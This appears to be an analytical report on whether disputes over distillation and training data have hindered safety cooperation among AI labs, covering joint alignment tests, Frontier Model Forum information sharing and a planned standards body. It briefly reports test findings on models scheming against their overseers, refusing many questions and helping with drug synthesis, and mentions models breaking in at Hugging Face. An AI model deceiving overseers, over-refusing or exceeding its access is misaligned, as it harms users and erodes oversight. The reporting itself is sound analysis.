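- In tests for made-up facts, they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more errors.
- In tests for scheming, such as deceiving the people in charge of the model, Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates.

Anthropic found that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Neither lab found a seriously misaligned model.

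These results don't show which lab's models were safer overall, because each lab knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them. OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions. For cooperation, it matters more that each lab let a competitor publish unflattering findings about its products. The risk was still limited, since OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public API.

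Anthropic closed that same API to OpenAI in July, so repeating the joint tests would depend on the exception for safety evaluations. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reported that the cut-off affected a different team, and that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said it had nothing to do with the tests. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access and hoped joint tests would become more regular.

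The two labs do not appear to have published a second joint evaluation. The cut-off may have discouraged one, but so may competition or a preference for independent testers, whose value OpenAI stressed in its 2025 report. Anthropic's researchers have continued to test frontier models with outside colleagues, for example in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), but that was not an exchange between labs.

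The labs later cooperated on other matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and the financial technology company Block founded a body to develop standards for AI agents, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Block Form Agentic AI Foundation*. These are technical standards, and each company benefits if its agents work with everyone else's software, so the project is weak evidence about whether the labs trust one another on safety.

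### A shared complaint about distillation

The accusations against Chinese labs in early 2026 led US labs to cooperate more closely. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun to share information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation that breached their terms.

The FMF's executive director, Chris Meserole, later gave Congress a more cautious account. According to Just Security, he said that antitrust law had forced members to take "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

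The two accounts are compatible because detecting distillation is different from countering it. One lab can tell another which network runs fake accounts and let the other lab decide what to do. If the labs agreed that none of them would serve that network, that would be a joint countermeasure, which a plaintiff could call a boycott. Bloomberg wrote in its headline that the companies had united to "combat" copying, but its article describes only detection. Some of the sharing may also have happened directly between labs, since Anthropic had said in February that it was giving technical evidence to others.

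Meserole had a reason to emphasise the legal obstacles, because his written statement of 4 June asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). But his account is still a better guide than Bloomberg's to how far the cooperation had gone by June, because he was speaking publicly about his own organisation, while Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources.

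US labs can gain from this cooperation even if they distrust each other. A Chinese lab that Anthropic blocks can turn to OpenAI or Google, so each company's defences depend partly on the others'. Meserole also testified that US models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. A shrinking lead threatens all three companies' sales as well as public safety.

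It is hard to tell how much of the labs' sharing of information about distillers is cooperation on safety. The loss of safeguards in distilled models is a safety concern, but the sharing also protects the labs' revenue. The evidence of cooperation on safety would be stronger if the labs had shared something that made them lose customers.

The case counts against a broad version of the claim, because the three companies' double standard about data did not stop them from working together against distillation. They already had an information-sharing agreement through the FMF, and the dispute gave them another reason to use it.

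### SpaceXAI

Musk's admission that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models came too late to explain SpaceXAI's absence from the FMF. He testified in April 2026, more than a year after the FMF's six members had signed their agreement without xAI. His rivals may have suspected the distillation earlier, but there is no evidence that their suspicion kept the company out.

SpaceXAI took part in more safety initiatives after the testimony. In early May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to review models before release, according to a Guardian report that Meserole cites. In September, Musk supported Amodei's call to slow down, and his company signed the White House Accord. Musk's September statement is better evidence of his position than the signatures on "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi Mowshowitz noted SpaceXAI's absence when he counted employees' signatures in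 July, but Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that all the frontier companies had joined in signing.

SpaceXAI has joined initiatives that require little trust between competitors, but has stayed out of the one in which labs tell each other about their models' weaknesses. We would expect this if the admission had damaged its rivals' trust, but also if Musk did not want to help OpenAI, which he was suing.

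SpaceXAI may also have less safety information to offer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade and moved it from fourth place to seventh. The other two failing companies, DeepSeek and the French lab Mistral, don't belong to the FMF either. US labs' complaints about distillation have not focused on Mistral, so a lab can be outside the FMF without a dispute of this kind. A poor safety record may make a lab less interested in joining, or less welcome. Staying out may also worsen its record, because its staff learn less from other companies.

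### Chinese labs

Chinese labs were already outside the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) when OpenAI began complaining about DeepSeek in early 2025. Four US companies founded the forum in 2023, and its six current members are all American. The complaints therefore did not cause the separation, although they may be making it harder to end.

Security policy explains more of the disruption to cooperation than disputes over data do. Bucknall and colleagues give several reasons why rival countries might avoid working together on AI safety. The research could make dangerous models more capable, help a rival catch up, or reveal information with military uses. A partner could also hide a backdoor in jointly built software. A government could have these concerns about a Chinese lab even if the lab had never distilled another company's model.

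US restrictions also apply to technology that nobody has copied. According to Just Security, the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days in 2026 because of concerns about their capabilities. Meserole's request for guidance suggests that labs are unsure what they can share under export control law, even with one another. A US lab that wanted to send Moonshot a detailed warning would have to consider the same law, whatever it thought of Moonshot's conduct.

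Security concerns have not prevented all cooperation between the US and China. In 2017 China overtook Britain as US researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers, and the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Bucknall and colleagues think that shared safety protocols and research on how to verify agreements may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. The *ai standards* page of the news aggregator gentic.news lists a report that the Chinese technology company Huawei had joined the Agentic AI Foundation despite US sanctions. If the report is correct, US and Chinese companies can still work together on technical standards, though Huawei is not one of the labs that US companies have accused of distillation.

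The accusations probably make safety cooperation harder in one way. The Frontier Model Forum's members now use it partly to detect Chinese distillers, and they would find it awkward to admit those companies as members. They would also worry that a Chinese member could learn how to avoid detection.

In response, Chinese officials and companies have defended distillation as a normal technique, denied the charges and accused US firms of similar conduct. These responses support the second step of the claim, that rivals resent uneven norms. But in the reported responses, no official or company threatens to withhold safety information or makes cooperation conditional on an apology, so it is unclear whether the resentment affects safety agreements.

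### The planned standards body

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on something more ambitious than the FMF. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that their leaders had started the summer with different ideas. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. OpenAI's Sam Altman favoured a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

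The companies chose a version of Hassabis's idea. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that they had discussed it before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, so the talks were not simply a response to the essay. Three days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane confirmed the companies' contacts and compared them to airlines helping one another with safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

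The three companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. That was still the latest reported timetable in late September. A fuller account appeared in 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article based on reporting by The Information. It lists four planned tasks:

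- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- specify how labs should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The working group had not decided whether the body would test models itself, who could join or how it would divide the work with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stan adds that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Without penalties, it could resemble the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme more than the nuclear industry's inspection system.

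The three labs are cooperating partly because of official pressure, not only out of trust. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the idea, according to 李. The White House then told the labs to agree on standards among themselves before it would get more involved.

The division between insiders and outsiders doesn't match the sides in the dispute over distillation. Meta belongs to the FMF, and no US rival has prominently accused it of distillation. But 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be exempt from the first round of evaluations because the working group had not settled what counts as a frontier model. Hoffman (2026) observed in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely* that Zuckerberg also had no interest in joint restraint.

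Another critic, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Like the complaint about data, his objection is that powerful companies write rules that suit themselves. This suggests that unfair safety rules could put smaller labs off cooperating even without a dispute over training data.

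### The feud between Anthropic and OpenAI

If distrust has limited cooperation between Anthropic and OpenAI, the feud between their leaders may be a bigger cause than the cut-off. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disputed limits on the military use of Anthropic's models, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI then announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

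Amodei responded with a memo to staff, which leaked in early March. *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (Goldman, 2026) reports that he called OpenAI's messaging "mendacious" and "safety theater", and many of Altman's statements "straight up lies". Altman had recently called one of Anthropic's advertising campaigns "clearly dishonest". The two men had also refused to hold hands for a group photograph at a summit in India.

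These accusations are more directly relevant to a safety agreement than the complaint about Claude Code was, because someone who believes a rival's safety work is theatre has little reason to trust its safety reports. Goldman therefore asked how much cooperation on safety anyone could realistically expect from the two companies.

The two companies cooperated more than might be expected given their feud. Bloomberg reported their joint work against distillation about a month after the memo leaked, and by September they were planning a standards body together. The models' break-in at Hugging Face in July and the public alarm that followed gave both companies new reasons to cooperate, and they might have gone further if their leaders had trusted each other. Still, a bitter argument about honesty and safety did not stop them from talking, so a quarrel over the use of a coding tool is unlikely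 to have been a greater obstacle.

### How much four cases can show

Only the first two cases involved safety cooperation that a data dispute could have ended. If such a dispute had a 30% chance of ending cooperation, cooperation would still have survived in both cases 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If the chance were 50%, it would have survived in both 25% of the time. Data disputes therefore seem unlikely to end cooperation nearly every time, but two cases are too few to rule out a substantial risk.

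The first two cases also required little of the labs. In the first, they tested models that were already on sale, and in the second, they exchanged information about a common adversary. They have not made a binding agreement to pause, so nobody can observe whether a data dispute would break one.

Some damage to cooperation would be invisible to outsiders. If Anthropic had quietly decided against a second evaluation because it no longer trusted OpenAI with Claude, outsiders would see only that the exercise had not been repeated. Labs also have little reason to disclose that they chose not to send a warning. Refusals to cooperate are therefore harder to count than public successes.

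Anthropic's relations with Google and OpenAI provide a little more evidence. Anthropic publicly cut off OpenAI over its competitor clause but is not known to have done the same to Google. If the dispute with OpenAI had caused lasting harm, Anthropic might have been more willing to work with Google than with OpenAI. Yet in 2026 it shared information about distillation with both and joined both in planning the standards body. The comparison is limited because people outside the labs can't see what Anthropic tells each of them in private.
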